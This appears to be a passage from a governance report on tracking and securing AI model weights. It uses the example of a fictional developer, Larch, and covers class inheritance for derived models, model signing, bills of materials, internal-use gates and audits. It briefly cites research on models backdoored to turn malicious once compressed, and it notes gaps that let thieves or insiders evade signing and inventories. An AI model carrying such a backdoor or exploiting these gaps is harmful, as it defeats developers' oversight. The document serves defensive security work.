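Just before release, the registry shows that the version ready for customers has a different hash from the one the safety team tested. Engineers had trained it for three more days to fix a formatting problem. Larch can release the tested version or test the new one. Gomez and colleagues include comparing hashes in their examples of control tests, and it doesn't require the auditor to see the weights.

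Two years later Larch withdraws Rowan. The inventory lists 31 copies, but the search finds two more, one in a cloud backup and one on a server from a finished project. Larch destroys the encryption keys for all but one copy, which it keeps offline for research. It also has to review the models it made from Rowan, because some are still in use.

### How copies inherit a classification

Staff fine-tune a model for particular jobs, compress it to run on fewer chips and distill it into smaller models. A company can't fully test each new version before somebody saves it. A practical rule is to keep each derived model in its parent's class until tests justify a change.

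The copy should keep the original model's restrictions but not its approvals. If Larch has cleared Rowan for release, it still has to test the compressed version, which may behave differently. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that an attacker can train a model to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once a user compresses it.

Rowan and four models derived from it show how the rule works:

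| Model | Made from | Starting class | Class after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | Larch's main training data | 3, from the forecast | 3 |
| Rowan without safeguards | Rowan | 3 | 3 |
| Compressed Rowan | Rowan | 3 | 3 |
| Mail sorter | Rowan's answers about customers' emails | 3 | 2 |
| Virus model | Rowan and the class 4 virus data | 3 | 4 |

The rule correctly keeps the compressed copy in class 3, because the copy can do nearly everything Rowan can and is easier to steal, taking up only half a terabyte at 4 bits per weight. The version without safeguards also stays in class 3, because a thief could have removed Rowan's refusals. Larch lets far fewer employees query this version, because an employee using it through the interface doesn't have to remove any refusals.

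The rule is too strict for the mail sorter, a model with 500 million weights that only sends each email to the right department. In class 3, the sorter couldn't run on the ordinary customer service computers where Larch needs it. Larch tries to retrain it for hacking on a small budget and fails, then checks whether it has memorised any emails. It has memorised a few, so Larch moves it down to class 2 rather than class 1.

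The rule is dangerously lax for the virus model, which would start in class 3 even though Larch trained it on class 4 data. Larch can correct this by treating the training data as a second parent and starting the model in the higher of the two parents' classes. The NSA's data guidance applies similar reasoning to the output of AI systems.

The corrected rule can still fail, because reinforcement learning may give a model an ability that developers would not expect from its parent model or its data. A model therefore needs a new test after substantial further training. Partnership on AI similarly recommends that developers renew their governance processes when an update greatly expands the capabilities of a model already on the market.

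Raising a model's class should be easier than lowering it. At Larch, anyone on the security team can raise a class immediately, but lowering one requires test results and approval from someone outside the team that wants to use the model. A discovery about one model also affects related models. If testers find that the compressed version of Rowan can write a new kind of attack, the original probably can too, and Larch needs to find every other model derived from the original.

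### Tools that carry the record

#### Model signing

The OpenSSF, an industry body that works on the security of shared software, released the first version of its model-signing tool in April 2025 and published a specification for the signature format that June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

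1. A program calculates a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key.
3. It saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model stays as it was.
4. The recipient decides whether to trust the signer, checks the signature, calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list.

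*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing one list that covers all of a model's files. Signing each file separately would make it harder to confirm that the files belong together. For very large models, the signing program can save time by hashing portions of a file in parallel.

A valid signature proves that the files haven't changed since somebody signed them, and that the signer controlled a particular key or account. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, accurate or fair. If an employee corrupts the model before signing, the signature will still be valid. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between.

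The same format can carry other claims, for example that a model was trained on a certain dataset or achieved a particular test score. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim may still be false. Recipients who discover that it is false know which signer to distrust in future.

Signing also does not keep a model secret. A stolen copy of Rowan would pass every signature check on the thief's computer. Signatures make it harder to pass off a model as someone else's work, and CoSAI suggests that they help developers assert ownership. But a thief could still claim Rowan as their own by discarding Larch's signature file and signing the weights again.

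The OpenSSF recommends signing through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an ordinary login, so nobody has to manage a long-lived key. The public version records signatures in a public log, so a developer with an unreleased model should run a private version, which the signing format supports.

The format's main weakness in 2026 is how it records relationships between models. Each signature file can hold only one claim, and Maruseac says that a model with a long history could need tens of files. Version 2 is meant to combine claims such as "model B is a compressed copy of model A" in a single file, but as of July the working group had not agreed on a design. The group had considered putting each claim on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line without anyone noticing. This would be a serious flaw in a safety record, because the deleted line might report a failed test.

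Developers have begun to sign the models they publish. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and the OpenSSF has been working with Kaggle, a platform for sharing data and models, to sign models on upload. IBM also signs models, but its documentation still calls the feature experimental. These examples don't show how many developers sign checkpoints that never leave the company.

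#### Bills of materials and registries

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of national cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary list of what such a bill should contain for AI. The list adds to the entries for ordinary software, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July, covers.

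The G7 list has seven groups of entries: the bill's own details, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. For a model, the entries include a hash, the training method and the earlier models it was derived from. For a dataset, they include its provenance and sensitivity, such as whether it contains medical records or information related to national security.

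The list has no matching entry for how dangerous a model is. The working group considered and rejected an entry for a system's autonomy, which would help people judge the damage a compromised system could do. The list also leaves out who within the company owns an asset and who approved its last move. Larch would have to add all of these, along with its rule on inheritance.

A bill of materials can be wrong. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof, as Sharif points out in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The G7 list includes a signature by the bill's author, which shows who signed the bill and that nobody has changed it since, but not that its entries are true. A developer needs both a bill of materials, to describe the model's ancestry, and signing, which can prove that a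 file is intact but doesn't yet handle ancestry well.

The records are usually kept in a registry, a database of model versions and information about them. Another OpenSSF project, GUAC, can turn signed records into a map of how assets depend on one another. In Maruseac's example, a company marks a dataset as out of date in GUAC and gets a list of every model that needs retraining. Larch could use the same search after discovering poisoned data or moving Rowan to a higher class. The search works only if staff recorded the connections when they made each model, because a compressed copy's hash is completely different from its parent's.

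#### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Two general, voluntary standards from NIST, the American standards agency, cover the organisational practices around these tools. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for an inventory of AI systems and procedures to retire them safely. A guide on secure development for generative AI (2024), which supplements NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, recommends protecting weights and training data from unauthorised access and changes, and giving recipients a way to verify a release.

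ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for managing AI across an organisation, including assigned responsibilities, regular internal audits, and controls on data provenance and event logs. A company can leave out a control if it justifies the decision. Outside auditors can certify a company against the standard. A certificate shows that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that it could stop a particular type of attacker from stealing its weights. Neither standard requires a derived model to have the same class as the model it came from.

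### Gates on internal use

For a model that may never be released, the most important decision point is the one before internal use. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 12 companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development, so their policies might not stop a dangerous model that stayed inside the company. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so these counts may have changed.

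Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated "High" needs security controls during development, but the company can wait until deployment to add the other safeguards. A model rated "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Meta's framework commits the company to stopping development if a model reaches the framework's critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk.

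Other gates apply directly to internal use, such as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra models. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research.

If a gate is defined by words such as "wider" or "large-scale", a model can spread gradually without ever reaching it. Larch avoids this by setting numbers in advance, such as 50 users and then 1,000. Before seeing any test results, the committee also needs to decide which results would close the gate. Otherwise, a team in a hurry can argue that almost any result is good enough.

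### Internal audit

Banks and listed companies commonly have internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to the board instead of to the managers they check. The EU's Code of Practice gives AI developers a reason to appoint them too, since signatories must assign responsibility for checking how they manage systemic risk and report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

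Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels, which examine the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and logs), and the way the company makes decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest and need scarce specialists. Audits of decisions are cheap and stay valid longer, but a company with excellent committees can still have broken monitors. A model's chain of custody falls mainly under systems and decisions.

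At each level, the auditors need to find out whether a control would work as designed and whether people use it. One test in the paper is to look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or changed a decision. Finding none would justify a closer look, but it would not prove that the framework is a formality, because there may have been nothing dangerous to stop. Another test is to look for models that the company deployed despite unresolved safety concerns recorded in the minutes.

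Audits are hard to time. High-risk areas in most industries are audited once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so about three would come out between audits. Gomez and colleagues recommend annual audits for governance, automated checks for fast-changing technical controls and rapid reviews after an incident. But a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, at least as long as Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally before announcing it, so only automated checks would have kept up.

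In-house auditors know the company and don't need to take secrets outside it, but outsiders may not trust them. An outside firm is more credible, but it knows less about the systems and has to receive sensitive information. The paper concludes that the best balance is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. It also warns against letting employees audit controls they recently helped design. Auditors who need to see weights or security details can work for a limited time in a closed environment that prevents copying. If the company refuses access, the auditors should say openly that they can give only limited assurance.

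In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that checks by or on AI developers covered controls across the whole organisation. Companies mostly paid for tests of particular models and for security certificates. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with outside assessors go deeper, but the four claims that Apollo Research will assess are about how models and monitors behave, not how many copies exist or where they are.

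### Where the chain breaks

Forgotten copies are the simplest failure and one of the hardest to rule out. A company can search its network for files with the same hash as a model, but the search will miss a copy that someone has compressed or saved in another format. Searching for very large files catches some of these, but it would miss a copy of Larch's mail sorter, which is only a gigabyte. The company therefore also has to control who can make copies.

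Contractors may hold instructions, datasets and test results that appear in nobody's inventory. After the breach at Mercor, its clients had to work out what it had been holding for them. The developer's inventory should list such material and its deletion date. A contractor's written assurance that it has deleted everything does not prove that it has, so it is safer to have contractors work on the developer's own systems.

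Cloud providers rely on other companies that the developer may not know about. One of the Fireworks breaches began at a provider that Fireworks' customers may never have dealt with. Contracts can require suppliers to name their own suppliers and to report a breach within a set number of days. If the developer keeps the encryption keys for stored checkpoints, someone who steals them from the provider can't read them. The checkpoints are still exposed while the provider's machines are using them, unless confidential computing protects them.

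Departing employees can take assets with them, as Ding did, or leave assets without an owner. When someone leaves, a company should review their recent file transfers and reassign every inventory entry in their name. It must also cancel any keys the person knew, because an exposed key works until someone cancels it, as LiteLLM's developers found.

Retired models get less attention than current ones, although their weights are just as easy to copy. Companies have good reasons to keep them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, partly so that researchers can study them. A lawsuit may also require a developer to keep a model or its data. One encrypted offline copy serves these purposes better than many copies on working servers.

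A retired model may become less sensitive as open-weight models catch up with it, so its owner can ask for a lower classification. That reasoning doesn't apply to private information the model has memorised, which might not be in any other model. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice isn't released from its duty to protect a model just by withdrawing it from sale.

### How well such programmes work

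There is very little evidence, and no published study appears to compare leaks at AI developers with and without a complete system of this kind. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they rarely describe their internal controls or failures. Gekker and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the AI field had yet to adopt systematic and lasting security practices, so researchers would have few mature programmes to study. Gomez and colleagues argue from experience in other industries and present no results from AI companies.

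When hackers broke into the American credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had left a known software flaw unrepaired. A Senate investigation later found that it also lacked a complete inventory of its computer systems. The case supports the argument for inventories, but it also shows that written policies achieve little when nobody checks whether staff follow them.

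Developers could produce better evidence with simple drills. An auditor could choose a retired model at random and give the company a day to find every copy, or hide a decoy weights file and measure how long the security team takes to notice. A company could also publish what share of the copies found in a search were already in its inventory. For Rowan that would be 31 out of 33, or 94%, although the true share could be lower because the search may also have missed some copies.
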